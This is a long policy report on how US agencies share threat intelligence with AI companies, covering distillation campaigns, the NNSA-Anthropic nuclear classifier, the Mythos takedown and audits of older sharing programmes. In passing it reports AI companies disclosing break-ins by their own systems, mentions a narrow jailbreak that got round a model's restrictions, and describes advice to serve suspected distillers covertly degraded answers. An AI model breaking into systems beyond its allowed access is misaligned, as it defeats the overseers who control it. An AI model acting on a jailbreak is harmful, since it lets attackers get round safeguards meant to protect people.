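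The warning came late for a company trying to protect its models. R1 had been out for almost 20 months, OpenAI had been banning suspicious accounts since early 2025, and Anthropic had named three of the six companies more than six months earlier. The White House had promised to share information four and a half months before the warning. The most recent information was about Z.AI, which had copied GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic could still have acted on that if they didn't already know it.

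The agencies may well have told the companies more, and earlier, in private. It would be odd for the government to have information on the campaigns in April and not mention it to OpenAI until September. But nothing in the advisory confirms that private briefings took place in those months, and the White House did not respond when Security Management, the magazine of ASIS International, asked about its dealings with companies after the April memorandum.

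The agencies had a reason to keep part of their advice private. They told companies to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without informing them, for example by limiting the depth of the reasoning or switching them to a weaker model. DeepSeek could read this advice in the published document, which also warned that Chinese companies test answers for such countermeasures. SecureWorld adds that honest heavy users may now wonder whether their answers are getting worse. A restricted briefing could have given OpenAI the same advice without alerting the suspected distillers, though it would have left out any company that wasn't invited.

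Not all American companies wanted this kind of help. According to Caixin Global, Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, published a letter on 24 July urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with the unauthorised taking of data. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. xAI's Grok is one of the models that the agencies say Chinese companies copied, but Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models. Officials deciding which companies to warn, and about whom, can't assume that the whole industry has the same interests.

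### Nuclear secrets and Claude

The government's nuclear work with Anthropic is a better example of classified knowledge changing what a company does, although it did not involve espionage or theft. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Claude could help someone build one. Anthropic could not have done this alone. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private company produces it. An engineer without a security clearance would have no good way to check whether a worrying answer from Claude was correct.

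The NNSA tested the model in a Top Secret computing environment, then drew up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power or medicine. Marina Favaro, who oversaw national security policy at Anthropic, told *Wired* in October 2025 that the list was controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's technical staff and other companies could use it.

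Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying. In August 2025 it announced that, in tests on artificial prompts, the classifier had caught about 95 percent of the questions about weapons and raised no false alarms. When Anthropic then ran the classifier on real conversations with Claude, some conversations about news from the Middle East set off false alarms.

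These are Anthropic's figures for its own product. Heidy Khlaif of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also questioned the NNSA's testing. She told *Wired* that if the model had never trained on sensitive nuclear material, a clean result might only reflect that gap in its training and wouldn't show that the tests were thorough.

Still, the NNSA solved the problem that Moss faces after her FBI briefing by turning secret knowledge into something that uncleared engineers could type into an ordinary computer. It could spend more than a year on this because the physics of bombs doesn't change much, whereas hackers may abandon a server within a week. The government also had a strong interest in the work because it was protecting its own secrets, while an agency that warns Anthropic about a thief is mostly protecting Anthropic's.

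### Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026

While working with Anthropic on nuclear risks, the government also clashed with the company over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March.

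The designation concerned whose products the military may buy and use. It didn't forbid the FBI from warning Anthropic about a spy, and neither side's public arguments show that warnings stopped. The designation could plausibly have made officials hesitate to give sensitive information to a company their own government had called a risk, or made a company in a lawsuit hesitate to let agencies look at its systems, but neither effect is documented.

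The second dispute was about Mythos 5, a model that is unusually good at hacking, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos mainly to organisations that defend computer systems. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that the government nevertheless forced Anthropic to take both models offline on 12 June. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a trick that got around the model's restrictions only in some cases. The two sides reached an agreement, and Anthropic restored access on 30 June.

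Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, blames the episode on a lack of standard procedures, complicated law and obstacles to sharing information. She compares it to a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went along, without agreed facts. She also thinks the government's actions seemed punitive and arbitrary, and that trust is now low. She was arguing for a new institution, so she had reason to stress how badly the old arrangements worked. But the two sides settled the matter in 18 days, which suggests that with better information they might have settled it before 12 June.

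In this case, Anthropic and the government probably each lacked facts the other had. Anthropic knew how its model behaved and how far the jailbreak reached. Officials might have known whether a foreign intelligence service was trying to use it, and such an attempt would have made a narrow jailbreak much more alarming. Hersman argues that knowledge of how hostile actors seek out and use dangerous AI capabilities stays behind "highly classified walls". She doesn't claim that such intelligence prompted the June decision, and the government may have had only a demonstration of the jailbreak.

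Relations did not break down completely. If the July date is right, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of copying Fable weeks after the government let Fable back online. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI listed Anthropic's models among those they wanted American companies to protect. The White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could each treat Anthropic differently at the same time. This helps a company that has quarrelled with one of them, but it also means that a good relationship with the NSA doesn't guarantee a warning from anyone else.

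### Warnings about spies

Much less is publicly known about human spies. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, OpenAI employees found a recorder in a conference room on 30 September. It had been there for about two days, and the company then contacted the FBI. The suspect had worked there since July 2025. According to the complaint, he asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms, and a chatbot account linked to his spouse was used to ask about recording devices. On 5 October he entered the room and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second device in a bag he had left unattended.

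OpenAI's own staff and systems supplied much of this evidence. The company said it had no indication that he took model weights, source code or customer data. It also called the case an example of how AI can help against such threats.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC in mid-October that espionage was something "our private-sector companies need to be wary of" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). He said that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical capability. The warning reached every AI company, but it gave their heads of security nothing new to act on, because it didn't identify who was approaching which engineers.

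In April 2026, AI companies briefed House staff in classified sessions. A headline about a "classified AI briefing" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the government warned the companies.

### What officials described in the autumn

On 1 October 2026, two days before the deadline for the partnerships ordered in NSPM-11, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said that coordination was improving "both on industry-to-government and within industry", as quoted by Starks. He did not list coordination from government to industry. The omission may have been accidental, but it matches most of the public record.

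Cairncross also described two pilot programmes, one with the Defense Department and CISA on defence infrastructure and another on rural hospitals. Neither warns AI companies about spies or hackers. On distillation, he stressed that the companies needed to secure their systems, and he thought they were increasingly aware of this. The day before, in another case of a company announcing its own findings, OpenAI had said that clusters of activity tied to Moonshot were part of a coordinated campaign.

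Some of the officials and agencies in this field were then replaced or absent, so a company that had spent a year getting to know the right people might have to start again. Trump's AI task force, which Clayton leads, began without an obvious role for CISA. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, described the agency as "nowhere to be seen", a month after it had co-written the distillation advisory. In November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Senators were questioning Trump's nominee to run CISA about proposed cuts to its budget and staff.

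The task force met on 12 November and discussed standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Those standards would mostly cover what companies report to the government. That focus is understandable, because over the summer AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own systems weeks or months late. The standards would also give officials a reason to set up regular channels to the companies, which they could later use to send warnings, although the task force's published account doesn't mention this.

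### Which companies hear

The September advisory was public, so a start-up with thirty employees could read it on the same day as OpenAI, without a clearance. But a small company would struggle to follow all of the advice. The agencies wanted companies to compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to models, because distillers spread their requests among them. A start-up sees only its own customers' activity and may have no contact at Google. SecureWorld notes that the agencies didn't specify who should organise the sharing or what legal protection the participants would have.

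OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can share information through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023, though antitrust concerns limit what they exchange there. Chinese companies also copied xAI's Grok, but xAI was not a founder of the forum, so it may have learned more from the advisory than the others did. The NNSA worked on the nuclear list with one company, which then planned to share its approach through the forum as well. A developer outside the forum would have to wait for someone to pass it on.

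Smaller developers have better grounds for complaint about rules they can't read. Under Executive Order 14409, the government uses a secret process to test how good a model is at hacking. A large company with cleared staff may be able to find out roughly where the threshold lies and plan for it, while a small one could spend a year training a model without knowing whether the NSA will designate it. The secrecy may be justified, but it gives the larger company an advantage unrelated to the quality or safety of its model.

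Agencies with few officials to spare will naturally warn the companies that spies target most. The advisory named models from only four American developers, and distillers have little reason to copy a mediocre model when they can query the best ones. That reasoning is weaker for theft of training methods, because a start-up with thirty employees might invent a technique worth stealing long before it has a famous model, a government contract or anyone assigned to deal with the FBI.

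## Audits and surveys of older programmes for sharing with companies

NSPM-11 doesn't require agencies to publish what they share with AI companies, so outsiders cannot audit it. But the government has shared threat intelligence with banks, power companies and defence contractors for much longer, and official auditors have often reviewed the results. Their reports are the best guide to what an AI company could expect from a similar programme.

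The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. Each large department also has its own auditor, an office of inspector general (OIG). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires seven of these offices to report jointly every two years and to count the clearances that agencies authorised for company employees. The latest report, the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024. Much of it concerns indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server.

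The auditors have covered five programmes that resemble what AI companies might be offered:

| Programme | Who takes part | How it works | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department's cybersecurity programme | Defence contractors | A web portal and threat reports, a few of them classified | No classified indicators shared with companies |
| Enhanced Cybersecurity Services | A few infrastructure companies | Commercial providers filter customers' traffic using classified indicators | Closed since December 2023 |
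| Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (Energy Department) | Electric utilities | Devices at the edge of a utility's network collect signs of attack, and reports go back to the industry | Running, but no classified indicators shared |
| Homeland Security clearances | Individual employees | The department sponsors a clearance so that agencies can brief the employee | 1,991 active clearances |
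| Automated Indicator Sharing | Agencies, companies and others | A free, unclassified feed that computers read directly | 105 participants, down from 304 in 2020 |

### What companies wanted in 2010

For GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2010), auditors surveyed 56 company representatives from banking, communications, defence, energy and information technology. They asked which services the representatives expected from the government and which they were actually getting. These are the shares who answered "to a great or moderate extent":

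| Service | Expected | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Timely and actionable threat information | 98% | 27% |
| Timely and actionable alerts | 96% | 27% |
| Actionable classified or sensitive information | 87% | 16% |
| A secure way to share information | 78% | 21% |
| Security clearances | 74% | 33% |
| Quick response to suggestions for improving the partnership | 69% | 10% |

Clearances had the smallest gap of the six. A third of the representatives were satisfied with them, but only 16 percent, roughly nine people, said they were getting the classified or sensitive information that a clearance is supposed to give access to.

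Not all the representatives thought classified access was worth having. One told GAO that it was of no value because they couldn't share the information, and that they would have preferred unclassified information that members could act on. A member of an industry council complained that agencies took too long to vet sensitive information before companies could receive it. Another official said members expected an answer within minutes. Staff at the industries' own sharing centres wanted material that fitted their sector and described the attackers' methods, so they could work out which defences would help.

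Leaders of the industry councils and sharing centres chose whom to invite to the survey, and GAO warned that the results don't apply to companies in general. Volunteers for such bodies probably care more about government information than most managers do. The survey also measured satisfaction, and a manager who has never seen a classified report can't know whether it would have stopped an attack. But the respondents had already joined the partnership and attended its meetings, so their low opinion of what they received is hard to dismiss.

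### Defence contractors

Under NSPM-11, officials can offer AI companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors get. The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center runs the main programme. The centre analyses attacks and shares its findings with contractors through an unclassified portal, which also carries contractors' own reports. The department sends separate reports to companies that its indicators suggest are affected. The NSA also works with defence contractors. Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force, exchanged unclassified information with at least 12 companies in 2021 and 2022.

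Auditors found that the department shared very little classified intelligence with contractors, although it has described its programme for them as a source of both classified and unclassified intelligence. In 2021 and 2022 the Cyber Crime Center produced five classified products for contractors, according to the Intelligence Community OIG's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023). In the next two years the department shared no classified indicators with companies. The two findings may not be strictly comparable, because a classified report about a hacking group's plans might contain no indicators. Even in 2021 and 2022, the center produced only about one classified product every five months for an industry that already has thousands of cleared employees and secure rooms.

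The department also authorised no clearances specifically for sharing indicators, but it had little need to, because its contractors get clearances through their contracts. The usual excuse for the shortage of classified indicators, that nobody at the company may read them, therefore applies less to defence contractors than to anyone else.

The programme may still be useful to contractors. They may value the unclassified portal a good deal, and the joint reports didn't test whether it had helped them. An AI company offered "the support that defence contractors receive" should probably expect a portal, forensic help and written reports, with classified information only occasionally.

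### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

Enhanced Cybersecurity Services was the most ingenious of the five programmes because a company could benefit from classified intelligence without any of its staff seeing it. The programme could have blocked a hostile server for a company like Pryce's, even though he has no clearance.

CISA shut down its service for sharing classified threat indicators with companies in December 2023. In the service's last year, CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with what it called a small number of critical infrastructure partners, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The unclassified feed carried more than a million indicators in the same year. In 2024 CISA shared no classified indicators with companies.

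CISA explained to the auditors that using classified indicators had cost more in technology and staff "than any assumed successes warranted". The word "assumed" suggests that after years of operation CISA still couldn't list attacks that the service had stopped. The agency didn't give the auditors a cost or a number of blocked intrusions alongside this explanation, so an outsider can't check the judgment. It may have been wrong, since blocking a single intrusion at some power companies could save enough money to cover a great deal of equipment.

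CISA closed a second system that month, EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, which had used classified indicators to protect civilian agencies' networks. It replaced the system with an unclassified service that stops computers from looking up the addresses of known malicious sites. The government had no trouble finding people with clearances for its own networks, so handling the secrets seems to be as much of a problem as the companies' lack of cleared staff.

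### Electric utilities

In the Energy Department's programme, the information comes largely from companies. Devices at the edge of each participating utility's network collect signs of attack, and reports based on that data go to the industry. The department also publishes analyses of risks to the energy sector, using its own data and outside sources, and has helped write basic security standards for small utilities.

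Sharing data from devices on utilities' networks addresses a weakness in warnings that start with the government. An agency that sees only foreign hackers' messages may not know which American companies they have reached, but a device on a utility's network can show that a particular server has just contacted that network. Other utilities can then look for the same server. This works best among companies that use similar equipment and face the same attackers.

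The Energy Department kept 32 active clearances for company staff in 2021 and 67 in 2022. It had shared classified indicators with companies before and still had a process for doing so, but it shared none in 2023 or 2024. Its auditors also reported that companies were tired of the number of indicators they received, many of them poorly described. A utility with two security staff can't investigate thousands of addresses a day, so it will reasonably ignore most of them.

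The joint reports don't give the number of participating utilities or of attacks that the devices exposed. They show that the programme was running and that its rules complied with the 2015 Act, but they contain little evidence of whether it succeeded.

### Clearances for company employees

Homeland Security sponsors clearances for people at companies that have no government contract, which makes its programme the likeliest route for a small AI developer. The joint reports give the number of clearances that it and the FBI authorised so that they could share information about cyber threats:

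| Agency | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 236 | 506 | 256 | 396 |
| FBI | 39 | 31 | 12 | 19 |

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found 1,819 active clearances in 2023 and 1,991 in 2024. The total rose by only 172, although the department granted 396 clearances in the second year. If both totals were taken at about the same time of year, more than 200 people lost or gave up their clearances, perhaps because they had changed jobs. A company that gets one person cleared may have to start again when that person leaves, and people in the AI industry change employers often.

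CISA told the auditors that there were enough clearances, though it was judging its own programme. In 2024 nearly two thousand company employees held clearances under the Homeland Security programme, but CISA sent companies no classified indicators. Those employees may have attended classified briefings, which don't necessarily contain indicators. For example, the Treasury's cybersecurity office went to classified meetings in 2021 and 2022 with bank officials whom Homeland Security had cleared. Nobody has published a count of such briefings, so a bank considering whether to apply for a clearance can't find out how often cleared employees at other companies hear anything useful.

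The FBI's figures are much smaller. They include short-term access for company employees after an abbreviated background check, which is the closest thing in the audits to a one-time read-in. Over four years the FBI reported 101 authorisations for all of American industry, and seven of the 19 in 2024 were still waiting for a decision when the auditors counted. A security chief at an AI company can't count on getting one. The figures cover only cyber threats, so they might leave out a clearance that let someone hear about a spy courting an engineer.

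The Treasury's cybersecurity office also reads classified reports, rewrites the useful parts at an unclassified level, has the department's intelligence office check the result, and sends it to banks. In 2021 and 2022 the office issued 7 alerts, 11 circulars and 59 shorter notices, though some of these were based on other kinds of sources. Bank staff didn't need security clearances to use them. The arrangement depends on officials who hold clearances and also understand banking well enough to know which details a bank needs.

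### Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing shows what happens when secrecy is not an obstacle. CISA set it up in 2016 as a free service that passes unclassified indicators between computers in real time. Participants can contribute indicators as well as receive them, and CISA hides the contributor's identity. The inspector general's figures show how unsteady it has been:

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
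|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | Not given |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 also came from a single source, a commercial security platform that joined that March.

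CISA's total for 2024 also exaggerates the recovery, because it adds together two collections of indicators, one for federal agencies and one for everybody. The new platform supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one. Both shares come to about 4.4 million, so these were probably the same indicators counted twice. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, compared with 1.1 million the year before. The service grew a little in 2024, but the tenfold increase in the total didn't bring a similar benefit to companies defending their networks.

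The quality of the shared information had been a problem for years. DHS OIG (2020) recommended that CISA hire the staff it needed for training and outreach, and DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving the information. Indicators were "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to a passage quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system under 2015 cyber* (2024). Commerce Department auditors later explained that many indicators lacked the context defenders need to tell whether they are still relevant. For example, a server address that hackers have abandoned may now belong to a legitimate business. CISA has since added a score to each indicator so that participants can filter out the doubtful ones.

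The Treasury stopped receiving the feed in early 2020. Its security centre took indicators from a commercial aggregator instead, even though CISA, part of the same government, offered its service free of charge.

The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views of the programme, and the ten who replied, all of them private, called it useful and effective. With a 7 percent response rate, the survey is weak evidence of what the other 125 thought, and companies that disliked the programme enough to leave were unlikely to be asked. The programme costs about $1 million a month, which in 2024 came to more than $100,000 for each participant.

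Secrecy didn't cause these problems, because nothing in the feed is classified. When no clearance is needed, warnings can legally go to everyone, but someone still has to find useful ones, explain them and keep doing so after the largest contributor has left.

### Late warnings and secrets on the wrong network

GAO returned to the subject in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023). It asked 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies, including industry councils and two sharing centres, open questions about what hindered information sharing. Thirteen of the 21 named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information, and thirteen named a lack of money and staff. Ten mentioned late warnings, nine mentioned information they couldn't act on, nine mentioned reluctance to share voluntarily, and eight mentioned weak relationships.

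Only seven of the 21 organisations were outside the federal government, so at least six of the 13 that complained about secrecy were federal agencies. Agencies have less reason to exaggerate the problem than companies, which have an interest in asking for more secrets than they need. All 14 agencies accepted that none of the six difficulties had been fully solved in their sectors.

A good warning can be worthless if it arrives late. Representatives of one outside body told GAO that the FBI briefed them on a threat about five months after identifying it. This is a single complaint, and the FBI may have had a reason to wait, such as protecting an investigation. But the Treasury's security centre reported similar delays within government, with information from CISA arriving weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Another Treasury office was satisfied with the timing of what it received.

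The Commerce and Justice departments had no means of moving indicators from classified sources onto the unclassified systems that needed protection. The Treasury's auditors reported that other agencies' threat information usually arrived classified, which greatly reduced its practical value, and that it often lacked any explanation once declassified. A cleared manager like Moss would have the same problem with the company firewall. The Justice Department couldn't get classified addresses into its own defences even with all its cleared engineers, so an AI company is unlikely to manage it alone. In 2023 GAO listed plans by CISA and other agencies to make the unclassified parts of such indicators easier to extract.

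Despite all this, both joint reports by the inspectors general concluded that sharing had improved over the previous two years, and neither made a recommendation. GAO has since repeated the inspectors general's 2023 finding that agencies met the requirements of the Act.

Part of the explanation is what the auditors checked. The Act requires agencies to set up procedures, and the auditors confirmed that these existed. They also checked whether agencies had adequate policies, classified their information properly and shared it in time with other agencies. They counted a warning as timely if it arrived in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible", so a warning could take weeks and still pass if the agency couldn't have moved faster. An agency could also comply fully while sending companies nothing classified, as the Defense Department did in 2023 and 2024.

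### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The inspector general's September 2025 report found that CISA had no approved plan for continuing Automated Indicator Sharing if the 2015 Act expired. CISA replied that it didn't intend to close the service soon and promised to finish weighing its costs and benefits by 30 June 2026. The Act's latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. If the Act lapses then, the public may lose the joint reports it requires, which are the only regular public count of clearances given to companies for this purpose.

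In September 2025, CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, responded to doubts about the agency's future by promising that it would concentrate on infrastructure, smaller organisations and sharing threat intelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Leader Prioritizes Threat Information Sharing* (2025). CISA had lost a large part of its workforce that year. About two weeks after his speech, the inspector general criticised the agency for doing too little to recruit participants, and it seems unlikely to do more with fewer staff.

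In March 2025 Homeland Security also abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the legal framework that let agencies and industry councils meet in private, exempt from the usual open-meeting rules for federal advisory committees. Agencies can still brief individual companies, but company lawyers may be more nervous about joint meetings, where people from rival firms and several agencies get to know each other.

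When GAO studied successful sharing organisations in 2001, all of them said that trust was essential and that it grew slowly, mainly through personal relationships. They also stressed continuity of leadership. When an official leaves, the agency loses his contacts, which take longer to rebuild than a budget that can be restored in a year.

### Why nobody knows how many attacks the warnings stopped

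Nearly all the figures in these audits count people with clearances, participating companies or shared indicators, and none shows that a warning prevented a theft.

Some of the difficulty in measuring the effect of sharing is unavoidable. If an agency gives a company the address of a hostile server, the company blocks it, and nothing happens, the hackers may have tried and failed, moved to another server the day before, or never been interested in that company. A company that ignored the warning might also see nothing happen. A proper measurement would require comparing similar companies with and without the warning, and no official wants to withhold a warning from half of them as an experiment.

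Officials have also been slow to measure results. In 2015 GAO found significant cyber risks in 11 of the 15 sectors it examined, but only a few agencies had ways to measure the threat and track their efforts, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure regulators need to improve cyber metrics* (2015). In 2023 GAO found that the White House's plan for improving information sharing still had no measures of results, and recommended adding some. The Office of the National Cyber Director agreed with the finding but rejected the recommendation.

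Prosecutions are no better as a measure. The Justice Department doesn't track how often information shared under the 2015 Act helps to convict anyone, and senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall using it as evidence. That is not very surprising, since most of the hackers are abroad and the information was meant to keep them out of computer networks.

Agencies could measure some intermediate steps. The Treasury's security centre searches its old logs for each indicator it receives. If a company did the same and found a match, it would have learned from the warning about a visitor it had missed, and it could report the match without revealing any trade secret. An agency could also record how many days it took to tell the company about a threat after learning of it. These figures would still leave out attackers who gave up, but they would be far more informative than a total of ten million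 indicators, most of them from one contributor.

### What applies to AI companies

Security clearances don't guarantee warnings. Companies in several industries had cleared staff, but agencies sent them little or nothing. An AI company that spends a year getting its security chief cleared should therefore also ask which agency will brief her, how often, and who will write the unclassified version for her engineers. A shared pool of threat indicators for AI companies would depend on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google even more than CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing feed depended on its largest contributors, and it would shrink badly if one of them left.

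The Defense Department's programme depends on a company having cleared staff, approved rooms and the department's own information on its network. Most AI companies lack these, though OpenAI has some of them through its Pentagon work. If officials used NSPM-11 to extend the same help to OpenAI's training methods and model weights, they would mostly be protecting the company's property rather than the department's information.

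The utility and banking programmes rely on departments that know their industries. The Energy Department has worked with power companies for decades, and the Treasury has officials who can translate an intelligence report for a bank. AI companies have no such department. They might count as part of the information technology sector, which includes software developers, but CISA alone is responsible for that sector and seven others. The NSA's AI Security Center might learn to translate intelligence for AI companies. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency showed in its work with Anthropic that officials can turn classified expertise into a list that uncleared engineers may use.

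The traffic entering an AI company includes its customers' conversations with its models. If the company installed a network device like the utilities', sending data from that traffic to the government would worry people much more than it does at a power station. The company could place the device only on its office network, but the device would then miss distillation, because distillers use the models as customers.

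CISA's verdict on the cost of classified indicators is harder to apply to AI companies. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services served only a few companies, so its fixed costs fell on a small group, and a service for AI companies would have the same problem. But the older programme handled thousands of indicators, each of which a provider had to protect. A handful of briefings a year on a foreign intelligence service's plans for one company would need far less equipment. AI companies also have unusually good engineers, who could do more with a well-explained unclassified warning than a small utility could.

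The audits are least useful for studying warnings about spies like Reece, who recruit people in person. The 2015 Act is about attacks on computer systems, so the inspectors general counted indicators and the clearances needed to share them. They did not count warnings about recruiters or suspected insiders, and the Homeland Security and FBI clearance figures were not meant to measure those warnings. The joint report therefore does not show how many companies, if any, the FBI warned about recruiters or insiders in 2024.

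## Classified warnings to companies in other industries

Agencies also warn companies outside their standing programmes, usually because something alarming has happened or seems about to. Senior officials often take part and can get secure rooms and permissions that an ordinary FBI agent might wait months for. The five cases below are therefore closer to the best an AI company could hope for than to what it would normally get.

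### Google and the NSA, 2010

On 12 January 2010, Google announced that hackers had attacked it. They mainly targeted the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, according to a summary of the D.C. Circuit appeals court's decision in *Electronic Privacy Info. Center v. National Security Agency* (2012). Within weeks, newspapers reported that Google had turned to the NSA for help. Their accounts of an agreement between the two relied on unnamed people, as extracts in a records request by the Electronic Privacy Information Center show. James Lewis, of the think tank CSIS, said, speaking generally, that companies often asked the agency to look at their code, according to IAPP (2010), a privacy professionals' association.

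The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the NSA for its communications with Google. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and in May 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. The judges reasoned that either answer might reveal whether the agency considered the attack on Google a threat to the government's own systems. The official record therefore doesn't establish that anyone at Google received a briefing, classified or not.

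Speaking in general terms, an NSA spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine (*Post reports on partnership between Google and the NSA to prevent cyberattacks*) that the agency's commercial partnerships help it secure technology for the Defense Department and other national security users. If the NSA helped Google, it could defend that help as protecting software that officials use. OpenAI could make the same argument today because it sells to the Pentagon, but a start-up with no government customers would find it harder.

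Google also improved its security at about that time. According to a court filing by the NSA (2010), EPIC had asked why Google didn't routinely encrypt Gmail before 13 January 2010. That was the day after Google's announcement, so the company probably began routine encryption then. But its engineers had just dealt with an attack on activists' email, so they had little need for the NSA to suggest encrypting it.

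### Briefings on China, 2018 and 2019

The briefings on China began because officials and senators worried that business leaders saw the profits to be made there and underestimated the risks, not because of any single attack. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, and several Republican colleagues arranged for intelligence officials to meet people from technology, finance, venture capital and universities. Warner called these meetings "classified sessions" when he opened a public hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2021). Committee members held 13 of them before the pandemic interrupted them, according to The Record.

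Those taking part included Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, and Bill Evanina, the government's counterintelligence chief, according to Euronews (2019). Fast Company's *This senator was Big Tech's friend—but is now its greatest threat* describes a session for venture capitalists on Capitol Hill. The investors put away their phones and watches and met Warner, Senator Marco Rubio and officials from the FBI and Homeland Security in an underground secure room. The room was the Senate's, so no investor had to build one. Most of the investors probably had no clearance and would have needed a one-time read-in, although the public accounts don't explain how officials authorised them.

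The subject was how the Chinese Communist Party targeted their industries. An investor can act on a broad warning by asking who is behind a fund or turning down its money, and neither step would reveal an informant. Executives can also give the necessary orders themselves, whereas someone in Moss's position has to persuade a colleague who may not be told the reason. But Vogel's employer would not have learned about the dinners with Reece from a general account of Chinese methods.

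In June 2019 Warner said that companies needed a better way of hearing about the threat, according to a C4ISRNET (2019) article on whether to declassify more intelligence. He also said that Beijing used the families of Chinese researchers abroad to blackmail the researchers into stealing intellectual property.

No public record shows how many people who attended the briefings changed a decision as a result. Chinese investment in American start-ups reached a record in early 2018 and began to fall that May, according to ExecutiveGov's *Chinese Investments in US Startups Drop Amid Wider Scrutiny of Tech Deals*. Chinese direct investment fell from $46 billion in 2016 to $5 billion in 2018. The briefings may have contributed, but Congress also gave the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States more power over technology deals in 2018, and the two countries were in a trade dispute. A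 Chinese investor who expected Washington to block a deal might have given up before any American executive attended a briefing.

Warner's case is the clearest evidence that such briefings can change minds. He once favoured closer economic ties with China, but said in a statement quoted by ExecutiveGov that his views changed after "many, many classified briefings". However, he had attended far more of them than any investor, and he had no Chinese business partner to lose.

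In 2021 Warner gave the warning in an open hearing so that the public could hear it. If a public version was enough to persuade executives, officials might have warned many more companies years earlier. But executives may take a warning more seriously after having their phones locked away, even if most of it has already appeared in newspapers. It is unclear from public accounts how much of the persuasion came from secret facts and how much from the setting.

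### Vaccine developers, 2020

In early March 2020, officials from several agencies drew up a list of medical organisations to protect. This was about two months before the White House announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme for developing a Covid vaccine quickly. The list included laboratories working on a vaccine and drug companies researching treatments, according to PubKGroup's *US Cyber Officials Try to Channel Liam Neeson*. The officials called the effort Project Taken.

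Bryan Ware, then a senior CISA official, told CyberScoop that companies in Operation Warp Speed received both classified and unclassified threat briefings. Defense officials met daily to follow the work, and Homeland Security assigned CISA employees to some of the best-known companies. *NSA aided cyber security and trusted computing in Operation Warp Speed* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2021) reports that the NSA supplied threat intelligence and security assessments, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property. None of these accounts gives the highest classification of the briefings or identifies who attended them.

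Of the five cases, this one is closest to what AI companies want. The government was helping private firms protect commercial secrets, and some of the best-known companies had a contact at CISA. That contact could hold a clearance and also know which of the company's systems needed repair.

CISA gave priority to about 30 main companies, according to The Verge Today, which quotes Joshua Corman, who worked on the agency's response. Many more companies helped develop, make and distribute the vaccines, and a hacker could target one of those instead. Similarly, a spy who finds OpenAI too well guarded could approach a supplier that handles some of its data.

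The availability of vaccines in America by December 2020 is poor evidence that the warnings worked. A hacker could have copied vaccine research without delaying the vaccine. Besides help from the NSA, the drug companies had decades of experience protecting valuable formulas, and the government was paying for much of their work, which gave them money for security.

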